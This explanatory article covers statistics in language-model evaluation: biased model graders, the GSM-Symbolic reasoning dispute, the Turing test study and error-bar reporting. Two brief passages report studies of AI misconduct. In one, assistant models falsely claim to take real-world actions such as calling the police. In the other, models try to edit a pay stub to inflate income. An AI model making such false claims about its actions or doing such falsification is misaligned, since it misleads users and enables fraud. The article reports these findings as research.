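Researchers often check a model grader against a small sample of human marks, report high agreement and then run ordinary significance tests on the grader's marks. Arawjo simulated this with deliberately biased graders and found that high agreement gave little protection against false positives. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For right-or-wrong marks, the false positive rate could be about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81.

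On five-point rating scales, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect", and fell to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because random grading errors hide a small bias. As these errors become rarer, agreement rises, but a test also becomes more likely to detect the remaining bias and show it as a real difference. These rates depend on the biases Arawjo simulated, so they don't show how many published results are wrong.

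Arawjo also gives an example with real data. Trained raters had scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from six providers then graded the essays, and Arawjo averaged their grades. Agreement with the raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic was 0.66, which counts as "substantial". Yet the averaged grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had marked essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low.

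Bias can also hide a real effect. In a simulated example, a new prompt improved a system's feedback by about 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The grader was biased toward long answers, so its marks showed no difference.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects for a grader's bias using a random sample of answers that people have also marked. In its basic form,

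corrected score = average grader mark on the other answers + average of (human mark − grader mark) on the sample

Suppose a grader accepts 700 of 1,000 answers. On a further 100 random answers it accepts 72, while people accept 66. The correction is −6 points, which lowers the score from 70% to 64%. If the grader and the people disagreed on 10 of the 100 answers, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/1,000 + (0.10 − 0.06²)/100)

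or 3.4 points, and the 95% interval is 57% to 71%. The grader's marks alone would have given a misleadingly narrow 67% to 73%. The 100 human marks alone would have given 57% to 75%, so the grader still adds useful information. A refined version, which Arawjo uses, gives the grader's marks less weight when they are a poor guide to the human ones.

In the essay example, the corrected test showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the test with 300 random samples of human-marked essays, and the result was significant in 5% of them.

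The benefit depends on r, the correlation between grader and human marks. With L human-marked answers out of N in total,

effective number of human marks = L/(1 − r²(1 − L/N))

With 30 human marks, 300 answers and an r² of 0.4, this gives the equivalent of 47 human marks, so using the grader is equivalent to adding 17. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader with an r² below 0.2 not worth using.

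The sample has to be random, and Arawjo advises at least 30 human marks for each model or condition. It also has to be separate from any sample used to improve the grader's instructions, because otherwise the grader would agree with people more closely on the sample than elsewhere and the correction would be too small. The method treats the human marks as correct, so if the markers use a faulty answer key, the corrected score will contain the same error.

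## The GSM-Symbolic dispute over a drop in mathematics scores

Qiu's templates came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that researchers at Apple and Washington State University built to test whether language models reason or copy patterns from their training data. Most models scored lower when the names and numbers in a problem changed, and the researchers concluded that the models do not reason formally. Two later analyses found the drop much less certain, largely because they made different assumptions about how much a score can vary by chance.

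### The benchmark and the claim

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) randomly chose 100 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They replaced the names and numbers with variables and generated 50 variants of each problem. This gave 50 sets of 100 problems, with one variant of every original in each set.

In one original question, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the model must find how many balls are in the tube. The variants change the names and counts but take the same steps to solve.

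The team tested 25 models, including four from OpenAI. Most were small models that anyone can download. For 22 of the 25, the average score on the variants was lower than the score on the 100 originals, and the median change was a drop of 5.9 percentage points. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants (average) | Standard deviation of the 50 sets | Fall, in standard deviations |
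|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 50% | 25.6% | 3.25 points | 7.5 |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.56 points | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 3.47 points | 3.3 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 2.99 points | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88% | 82.1% | 3.38 points | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.87 points | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.58 points | −0.9 |
| Llama3-8b | 61% | 74.6% | 2.94 points | −4.6 |

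Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

GSM-Symbolic's chart of the declines makes the pattern look more uniform than it was. It measures each fall from the model's score on all 1,319 GSM8K problems instead of the 100 originals, which turns o1-mini's rise of 1.5 points into a fall of 0.6. It also omits three models, including Llama3-8b, which did much better on the variants.

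### The "one standard deviation" criterion

To argue that the drop was real, Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out that a model's score on the originals was often more than one standard deviation from the average of its 50 variant scores, usually on the high side. They counted 21 of the 25 models. (By their own table, 20 are that far above the average, and Llama3-8b is that far below it.)

In a bell curve, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the average. Even if the originals were no easier than the variants, about four of the 25 models would therefore score that far above their average by luck. Twenty did, which is far more, but their results are not independent because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to contain convenient numbers, many models would benefit at once.

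The team also ran a formal test, which has a more serious fault. They used a one-sample t-test to compare the average of the 50 variant scores with the original score. That test treats the original score as a fixed number, as if chance had played no part in it. For o1-mini, the standard error of the average is 1.58/√50, or 0.22 points, so the gap of 1.5 points gets a p-value below 0.001, although o1-mini did better on the variants.

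Suppose the original questions were a 51st set of variants. If s is the standard deviation of the sets' scores, the gap between the new set's score and the average of the other 50 has a standard deviation of s√(1 + 1/50), or 1.01s. Any gap above 2.01s/√50, or 0.28s, counts as significant in the t-test, so the test would wrongly classify about 78% of ordinary sets as different from the rest.

Allowing for luck in the original score raises the threshold from 0.28 to 2.03 standard deviations. At the higher threshold, eight of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. This corrected test applies only to the 100 chosen problems and assumes that the variant scores follow a bell curve.

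### How much variation to expect

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found the variation between sets striking in itself. Gemma2-9b scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, even though only names and numbers had changed.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied that a model can reason consistently and still make arithmetic slips, as people do, so its score will vary. They treated each answer as an independent trial and calculated 95% Wilson intervals for the scores on the original questions. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which got 74 right, the interval is 64.6% to 81.6%, and its scores on the 50 sets ranged from about 69% to 81%. For GPT-4o, the interval is 88.8% to 97.8%, and its scores ranged from about 91% to 98%.

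The match is worse for some models. Gemma2-9b's interval is 79.0% to 92.2%, but its average on the variants was 79.1%, so roughly half of its 50 scores must lie below the interval. Comparing the variant scores with an interval around the original score also fails to separate whether they are lower from whether they vary too much.

The spread of scores supports Ivanova and colleagues. If trials were independent and true accuracy were 79.1%, scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. Gemma2-9b's standard deviation was only 3.0 points, and all 25 models varied less than they would have if trials were independent. Every set contains the same 100 templates, and a template that a model always or never solves adds no variation between sets.

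Adding two clauses to each GSM-Symbolic problem lowered Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy from 79.1% to 41.8% and doubled the standard deviation from 3.0 to 6.0 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the extra variance as a sign that pattern matching had become harder. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that variance rises anyway as accuracy falls towards 50%. This explains only part of the increase, because accuracy over 100 independent answers cannot have a standard deviation above 4.9 points when it averages 41.8%. Smaller sets of problems, or some dependence between answers in the same set, would explain the rest.

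#### The reply

A later revision of *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) accepts that the declines are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejects those assumptions. It argues that a model that truly reasons should solve either every version of a problem with different names or none of them. Such a model's score would not vary, so the revision treats any variation as evidence against true reasoning and considers a significance test unnecessary.

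That position is coherent, but it means a single careless mistake would disqualify a solver, human or machine. It is also irrelevant to whether scores fall. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, the scores of the six models they plotted varied, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.1 points, but five of the six scored slightly higher on average than on the original questions.

### Fisher's exact test and its low power

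Ivanova and colleagues tested each model's decline with Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. Phi-2, for example, solved 53 of 100 originals and about 2,070 of 5,000 variants. The test treats the total number of right answers as fixed. Its p-value here is about 0.02, which is the probability that chance alone would divide those answers between originals and variants at least this unevenly.

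At the 5% level, four of the 25 models differed. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better.

Two of those four results probably come from errors in the published table. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are base models, which have had no training in following instructions. In the table, each has the same variant average and standard deviation as its instruction-trained version, although the two versions' scores on the originals differ by 17 points for Gemma-7b and 13 for Llama3-8b. When other researchers reran both base models in 2026, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4% instead of rising. The other two results, for Phi-2 and Mistral, would not be significant after Holm's correction for 25 tests.

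Even so, the 21 non-significant results are not evidence that those models were unaffected, because the test has little power with only 100 originals. Having 5,000 variants barely helps, since most of the standard error comes from the smaller group. For a model with an accuracy near 80%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 11 points, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a drop of six points, which is close to the median.

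Fisher's test also doesn't account for the pairing between each original and its own variants. For Gemma2-9b, the standard error of the difference is about 4.1 points if the two groups are treated as unrelated, compared with 3.0 if it is estimated from the spread of the 50 sets. The model's drop of 7.9 points has a p-value of about 0.06 by Fisher's test, but is significant by the corrected test above. Ivanova and colleagues had only the published totals, so they couldn't pair the individual problems.

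### The direction across models

Scores can tend to fall across many models even if the drop is not significant for most of them. If each of 25 independent models were equally likely to rise or fall, a split as uneven as 22 to 3 would occur about once in 6,400 evaluations. But the models aren't independent. Many belong to the same family, and five pairs in the table have identical variant scores.

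Ivanova and colleagues therefore chose one model from each of seven families and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test involves ranking the seven score changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and adding up the ranks of the models whose scores rose. If each score is as likely to rise as to fall, all 128 (2⁷) patterns of rises and falls are equally likely. Only three give a total of 2 or less, so a total of 2 has a one-sided p-value of 3/128, or 0.023, and a two-sided p-value of 0.047.

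Those are the p-values they reported for the largest model in each family. For the smallest models, the two-sided p-value was 0.078. They called this weak evidence of a decline, but this test can't provide strong evidence with only seven models. Even if all seven scores had fallen, the two-sided p-value would have been 2/128, or 0.016, which is not significant at the 1% level.

The signed-rank test also can't rule out luck in the 100 original problems, which all the models shared. Writing templates for another 100 GSM8K problems would remove that doubt, but testing more models on the same problems would not.

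### Larger numbers in the variants

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for Sophie's toys could never generate the original problem, which has 62 toys and an answer of 14. The template requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, so a model could score lower without reasoning any worse.

They estimated the size of this effect by giving two models simple addition problems and measuring how accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had an estimated 82.1% chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters the size of the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template, which may not be typical.

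Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution needs three calculations and errors are independent, the share of solutions free of arithmetic errors falls from 96.7% to 95.0%. That would account for less than two of the 7.9 points the model lost.

The separate tests of names and numbers also suggest that number size is only part of the explanation. Phi-3-medium scored 89% on the original questions, 91.8% with new names and 89.0% with new numbers, but 82.5% when both changed.

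### Mixed models on 20 models

A 2026 reanalysis reran 20 of the open models and recorded the result for every problem. These results let it compare each original problem with its own variants, using a mixed model.

Eight of the 20 models scored significantly lower on the variants, and none scored significantly higher. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. After Holm's correction, only Phi-2's decline, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. The corrected results are the right ones for identifying particular models that declined, but they are less informative about models in general.

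The overall pattern was much the same as in the original study. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the median drop was 5.8 points. But individual scores differed from the published ones by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the variants, perhaps because the model versions had changed or the prompts differed slightly. The largest of these differences are several times the typical drop in dispute.

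The reanalysis also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given value differs by up to 12 percentage points between the originals and the variants (p < 0.001). With number size added to the mixed model, four of the eight language models still showed a significant decline before correction, but only Phi-2 did after correction.

In the other four models, the decline is no longer significant after the adjustment, but number size explains only part of it. The share is between about a fifth and a half, measured in log-odds, the scale the mixed model uses. Gemma-2b's odds of answering a variant correctly were 0.42 times its odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times afterwards. The estimated effect barely changed, but the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08.

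Changing the answer format gave stronger evidence that arithmetic matters. When the eight models wrote short Python programs and a computer did the calculations, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Its large drop had disappeared, which suggests that it could usually set up the problem but not calculate the answer. With a more detailed program format, none of the eight models declined significantly. Some declines also vanished when the worked examples in the prompt were reworded, which larger numbers can't explain.

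Overall, the evidence favours a real drop of a few points for many small models of that period. It does not show that the models could not reason, because harder arithmetic, leaked test problems and sensitivity to the prompt format could all lower scores on the variants.

### Problems with irrelevant clauses

One result in the original study is statistically significant under every test. For a version called GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total.

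o1-preview scored 17.5 points lower than on the full GSM8K test, GPT-4o 32.0 points lower and Phi-3-mini 65.7 points lower. Using Fisher's test, Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for every model. The signed-rank test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.016 for both groups of seven models, the lowest possible for seven models. Ivanova and colleagues considered these the most interesting results for the debate about reasoning.

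The tests show that scores fell, but not that the models failed to reason. A reader might assume that the question mentions the small kiwis because they shouldn't be counted. In March 2026, other researchers tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original GSM-NoOp problems were not public, so the researchers had a language model write 945 new ones, which also produced a large drop. A second language model classified only 117 of the added clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, scores fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was significant.

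With so few problems, the rerun could have missed a drop of a few points, but not a drop of 32 points. The two models that audited the clauses often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of the problems and the other 36%, but scores didn't drop significantly on either selection. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain every failure in the original study. In one problem, the task is to work out what school supplies cost now from their current prices. The problem also includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly took 10% off.

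### Scores in 2026

According to the March 2026 rerun, leading models have saturated the standard version of GSM-Symbolic, which has no added clauses. GPT-4o already averaged 94.9% in the original study.

The benchmark can still separate small models. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) uses it to test a new training method for "genuine reasoning". Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% without extra training, 70.7% after ordinary training on worked solutions and 79.6% with the new method. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% after ordinary training and Qwen3-4B scored 70.5%, and both reached 78.4% with the new method. Gains of eight to ten points over ordinary training would be much larger than chance would explain on 5,000 independent problems, but the benchmark's 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, so the evidence is probably weaker.

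## How published evaluations report significance

*GSM-Symbolic* uses an unsuitable significance test, but most papers that introduce a benchmark use none. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. To qualify, a paper had to introduce a new benchmark or substantially change an old one, and use it to test what language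 models can do with text or images.

One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, and 46 randomly chosen papers got a second review. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to the same answer on 76% of papers. The question about statistics may have been easier than average, but the 16% is still a rough figure. Its 95% Wilson interval, 12.8% to 19.6%, doesn't account for reviewers' errors in classifying papers.

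The 16% also includes papers that gave error bars but ran no significance test, so the share with a test could be smaller. Bean and colleagues later describe the 16% as the share that did "any statistical testing", and other writers repeat that description. The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how often developers report statistics when they release a model. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

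Most of these papers could have used the methods described so far. Exact match with a key was used to mark at least some answers in 81.3% of them, and the resulting right-or-wrong marks suit a Wilson interval. The assumption that the questions are a random draw is harder to defend. Only 17.1% of the papers used any questions drawn at random from a defined set, while about 39% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get.

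It is unclear whether reporting has improved. Bean and colleagues give one figure for the whole period, which mostly reflects the later years because the number of benchmark papers grew every year. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes a recent increase in error bars in developers' social media posts, but that is one researcher's impression. Careful papers from 2026 don't establish a trend either, because about 70 of the papers in the review also reported some statistics.

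### A Turing test with results in both directions

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will pick the AI system as the human 50% of the time, so 50% is the chance level, and a system's win rate can be above or below it.

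The interrogators came from two groups, psychology undergraduates and paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific, who together played 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two prompts. One gave minimal instructions, and the other added the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines. The table gives the counts for each group with 95% Wilson intervals calculated from them.

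| System | Wins, Prolific | 95% interval | Wins, undergraduates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 111 of 147 | 68.0% to 81.8% | 74 of 107 | 59.9% to 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 90 of 139 | 56.5% to 72.2% | 49 of 108 | 36.3% to 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 33 of 70 | 35.9% to 58.7% | 14 of 53 | 16.4% to 39.6% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 32 of 76 | 31.6% to 53.3% | 18 of 65 | 18.3% to 39.6% |
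| ELIZA | 20 of 73 | 18.5% to 38.6% | 11 of 60 | 10.6% to 29.9% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 18 of 71 | 16.7% to 36.6% | 9 of 54 | 9.0% to 28.7% |

Jones and Bergen state whether each significant result is above or below chance. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups, and ELIZA and GPT-4o won significantly fewer. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance. They also publish the counts, so readers can check the tests, which is useful because some of the printed figures are inconsistent. For Llama with the persona among undergraduates, the printed z of −0.961 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, not the printed 0.08, although neither value is significant.

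The design also avoids one source of dependence. Each interrogator was meant to face GPT-4.5 and Llama once each with the persona, so an unusually gullible person could add at most one win to each model's total.

The summary of Llama's result is harder to defend. According to the abstract, Llama with the persona won 56% of its games, not significantly more or less often than the people it played against. The combined count is 139 of 247, which has a p-value of 0.049 by the score test and about 0.056 by the exact test, so whether it is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the test. Combining the Prolific and undergraduate groups also hides a large difference between them. Llama won 64.7% of its games with Prolific participants, significantly more than half, but 45.4% with undergraduates (p is about 0.002 for the difference).

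#### Passing by a null result

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, which makes a small study easier to pass than a large one. A system with a true win rate of 40% would fail only about half the time in a study of 76 games, but 89% of the time in a study of 200. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games against Prolific participants, and Jones and Bergen call it indistinguishable from humans in that group. The confidence interval for its win rate extends down to 31.6%, and at that rate interrogators would identify the human more than two times in three. Supporting the word "indistinguishable" would require an equivalence test with a stated margin.

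"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" includes ELIZA to check whether interrogators were simply guessing. Interrogators chose ELIZA over the human only 23% of the time, so they were not guessing. This result shows that the study could detect a very large difference, but not that it could detect one of ten percentage points.

With the persona, GPT-4.5 had a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on a null result. A win rate of 73% means that interrogators responded to a difference between the model and the person, usually taking the model for the human, so the two weren't strictly indistinguishable.

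### Ten, twenty or a hundred trials per score

When every score comes from the same number of trials, one short table can hold all the intervals. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) cast eight models as assistants in places such as a bar or a water park, gave them no tools, and counted how often they claimed to be taking a real-world action, such as calling the police. Lee ran each model 100 times in each of 17 scenarios, which gave 136 scores from 13,600 sessions. A Wilson interval depends only on the count and the number of trials, so Lee lists 95% intervals for the 37 different counts that occurred. The interval is 0% to 3.7% for a count of 0 and 30.9% to 49.8% for a count of 40.

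All 100 sessions behind a score used the same text, so its interval reflects only the randomness of a model's answers to that text. Lee acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording.

To compare types of scenario, Lee treats each model as one observation. All eight models claimed impossible actions more often when several people spoke in the scenario than when one person described it. The exact signed-rank test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0078 (2/256), the lowest possible with eight models. Lee correctly concludes that the test confirms a consistent direction but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Lee names Qwen and GPT as the only models whose rate was lower with several speakers in a dispute over a poolside spot, but Gemma's count was also lower, at 92 instead of 100, and its two intervals don't overlap.

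In *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to raise the income on a pay stub, worded the request in three ways, and counted how often each model tried to edit the file. Most of the 45 scores are based on only ten trials each. They give a 95% Wilson interval for every score and note that zero attempts in ten trials is "an observed result, not a guarantee", because the interval extends to about 28%. They ran no significance tests and describe the scores as a summary of one experiment. Five of the 450 planned trials had no usable result because of technical errors, and they excluded these instead of counting them as refusals.

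Even ten trials per request can reveal a very large effect. GPT-6 Astra tried to edit the pay stub in 0 of 10 trials when the request mentioned a loan application and in 10 of 10 when it gave no reason. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for this difference. The two requests also differed in other ways, so the test can't show that mentioning the loan caused the refusals, and Ren and colleagues don't say that it did.

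#### A claim stronger than its test

*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests world models, which predict what a robot's cameras and sensors will register as it acts. In one experiment, a real robot succeeded in picking up a potato chip in 3 of 20 attempts without touch sensors and 9 of 20 with them. Jin and colleagues call this, together with results from a simulator, "direct evidence that tactile feedback is indispensable" for tasks with a lot of contact.

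The paper's appendix is more cautious, giving 95% Wilson intervals of 5.2% to 36.0% without touch sensors and 25.8% to 65.8% with them, and noting that these intervals don't test the difference between the two rates. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.08, while an ordinary score test gives 0.04. On a second task, wiping a table, the counts were 4 and 6 of 20, which is no evidence of a difference. Touch sensors probably help with the chip task, but "indispensable" would be wrong even with a tiny p-value, because the robot succeeded three times without them.

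In the simulator results too, ten trials are enough to establish some differences but not others. On a plug-insertion task, one model succeeded 10 times out of 10 and another 7 out of 10. Jin and colleagues write that the first outperformed the second, which is true of these trials, but the p-value is 0.21. On a bottle-lifting task, a baseline system succeeded 8 times out of 10 and every world model failed all ten trials. That difference is well supported, with a p-value of 0.0007.

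Jin and colleagues also trained robot controllers inside the world models, tested each controller repeatedly during training, and reported its highest success rate on the test episodes. They describe this rate as the upper limit of what training achieved, and note that their intervals elsewhere don't account for picking the best of several results. Retesting the controllers on new episodes would show how much of each peak was due to chance.

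### Thresholds fixed in advance

Choosing a threshold before an experiment prevents researchers from adjusting it to suit the result. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) published thresholds in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* for a study they had not yet run. The study will hide a fact at different places in a very long text and measure how often Kimi K3, a model with a new design, can retrieve it. If recall near the end of the text is within five points of recall near the start, they will count uneven reading as fixed. They will count a gap of more than 15 points as not fixed and anything in between as inconclusive.

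They also planned the number of trials. To estimate a proportion to within ε at 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.25/ε² = 0.96/ε²

trials when the true accuracy is near 50%. That is 97 trials for a margin of ten points, 196 for seven and 1,068 for three. Each trial here requires the model to read a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so they chose seven points, with 196 trials at each of 11 positions in the text. A margin of three points would cost more than five times as much.

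The five-point limit on the gap depends on the extra precision, although Rizwan and colleagues write that none of their thresholds does. If the 11 positions are evenly spaced, the first and last quarters of the text each contain three positions, or 588 trials. The standard error of the gap is then √(2 × 0.25/588), or 2.9 points, and its 95% margin is 5.7 points. A measured gap of four points would count as fixed even though the true gap could be nearly ten. They plan to report a Wilson interval for the gap, but they will need a method for differences because the ordinary Wilson formula applies to a single proportion.

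Rizwan and colleagues use chance levels well in a pilot study of small models. There were 12 possible answers, so blind guessing scores 8.3%. Four of them appeared in the text, so a model that guessed among those four would score 25%. The researchers count only scores above 25% as retrieval. With 384 trials, a score has to exceed 29.3% to be significantly above 25% at 95% confidence. Their baseline model scored 32.0% on short texts but only 26.3% on texts eight times as long, and they do not claim that the model could still retrieve answers at the longer length.

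They also don't take the failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. A design change that had strongly reduced one problem in a large model made little difference in their small ones. Results varied between training runs by far more than that difference, so they call the comparison inconclusive and argue that tests on small models can't settle the question for large ones.

### Win rates and balanced accuracy against 50%

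Some papers count how often one method beats another, and readers naturally compare the win rate with 50%. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) studied which internal features of a model stay the same when it solves a problem in different languages. They trained an old and a new version of a tool for finding such features on 78 layers of five models. The new version won at a layer if swapping its features between languages disturbed the model less than swapping the old version's features.

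They sorted the layers by how many features the languages already shared and gave 95% Wilson intervals for the win rates.

| Features already shared | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15% | 18 of 37 | 49% | 33% to 64% |
| 15% to 60% | 20 of 24 | 83% | 64% to 93% |
| More than 60% | 1 of 17 | 6% | 1% to 27% |

The paper concludes that the new version reliably helps in the middle group, does harm in the last and has no systematic benefit in the first. If the layers were independent trials, the conclusions about the middle and last groups would match the intervals. The conclusion about the first group would be slightly too strong, because 18 wins out of 37 is also compatible with a true win rate of 60%.

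However, the layers are far from independent. All 20 wins in the middle group came from two Qwen models, and the four losses came from Phi-3. In the last group, all 16 losses came from Gemma, and the single win came from a Qwen model. The new version won on every Qwen layer and lost on every Gemma layer, so the wins could depend on the model rather than on how many features the languages share. Bogdanov and Huang call their grouping descriptive and suggest testing more models from each family. With only five models, two of them closely related, the intervals in the table are much too narrow to support a claim about models in general.

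In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) also use 50% as the chance level, but for a different kind of score. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from a language model's internal activity, things such as whether a character in a story acted on purpose. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases. A classifier that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores at chance, 50%, however common "yes" is.

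The usual threshold formula doesn't fit balanced accuracy when one answer is more common. For a guesser, the standard error is

√((0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₀)/4)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. With 160 of one and 40 of the other, it is 4.4 points, compared with 3.5 for an even split of 200. The 95% threshold rises from 56.9% to 58.7%, because the 40 rarer cases count for half the score.

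### Error bars in developers' charts

Developers have no common practice for error bars, as the examples collected in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* show. Google DeepMind gives standard errors with the accuracy of a mathematics system. Scale AI, a company that runs leaderboards, prints a margin after each score and labels it only as a "range". Only two views of Epoch AI's interactive charts identify the bars as standard errors. METR was the only organisation in the collection to draw labelled 95% intervals, though the bars are so faint that they are easy to miss.

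Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" but gave no confidence level. If this means that Anthropic resampled the model's repeated answers to each problem, the bars show uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, not in generalized accuracy.

#### Standard errors or confidence intervals

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that bars of one standard error make readers too confident. Such a bar has a confidence level of only about 68%, but many readers take it to contain nearly every plausible value. The essay's first example is a chart in which GPT-5.5's bar doesn't overlap any of the others. The bars do overlap when redrawn as 95% intervals, which are about twice as long.

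Two scores can have one-standard-error bars that don't overlap and still not differ significantly at the 0.05 level. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their bars just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart, which gives a z of 2/√2, or 1.41, and a p-value of 0.16. If one model gets 140 of 200 questions right and another gets 154 of a different 200, their bars don't overlap, but the p-value for the difference is 0.11.

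Bars for 95% intervals lead to the opposite error, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant. The essay accepts this stricter test as appropriate caution, since benchmarks also have errors that no interval measures. That is reasonable for deciding which model looks best. It works less well when a developer wants to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, because the overlap could hide a real increase in danger.

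Miller's advice to print standard errors in brackets applies more to tables than to charts. The essay's advice is also to report standard errors, but not to draw them as error bars. When answers are marked right or wrong, it is better still to publish the number of right answers and the number of trials, because readers can calculate the other statistics from them.

In 2014 experiments cited by the essay, Correll and Gleicher found that readers of bar charts tend to consider values below the top of a bar more likely than values the same distance above it. People judged uncertainty more accurately from charts with gradually fading colour, which the essay proposes. Violin plots, which are widest at the most plausible values, worked about as well.

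### What NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask for

According to Arawjo, both bodies' proposed guidelines ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and to take steps to reduce errors when a language model grades the answers. The guidelines do not recommend methods for small samples or model graders, so an evaluator with 30 questions could follow them by reporting a Wald interval.

Guidelines from other fields also don't prescribe a particular statistical method. One set for software engineering calls for "appropriate inferential statistics" and suggests the bootstrap among other methods, although Arawjo found in simulations that bootstrap intervals were unreliable on small tests. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score, but don't specify how.

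Software may have more influence than guidelines, because many developers use whatever their tools display. Arawjo reports that two popular commercial tools for evaluating language models, Weave and promptfoo, had no measures of uncertainty when the paper was written. Another tool shows 95% intervals without explaining how it calculates them. Arawjo's earlier program, ChainForge, drew bar charts without error bars.

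### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for an invented study of situational awareness. Two models, A and B, read 200 conversation transcripts and decide whether each comes from a test or from real use.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trials | 200 transcripts from 200 separate sources, one attempt by each model, no refusals |
| Chance level | 50%, with 100 transcripts of each kind |
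| Confidence level | 99%, two-sided, fixed before the first run |
| Significance threshold | 119 or more right answers for above chance, 81 or fewer for below |
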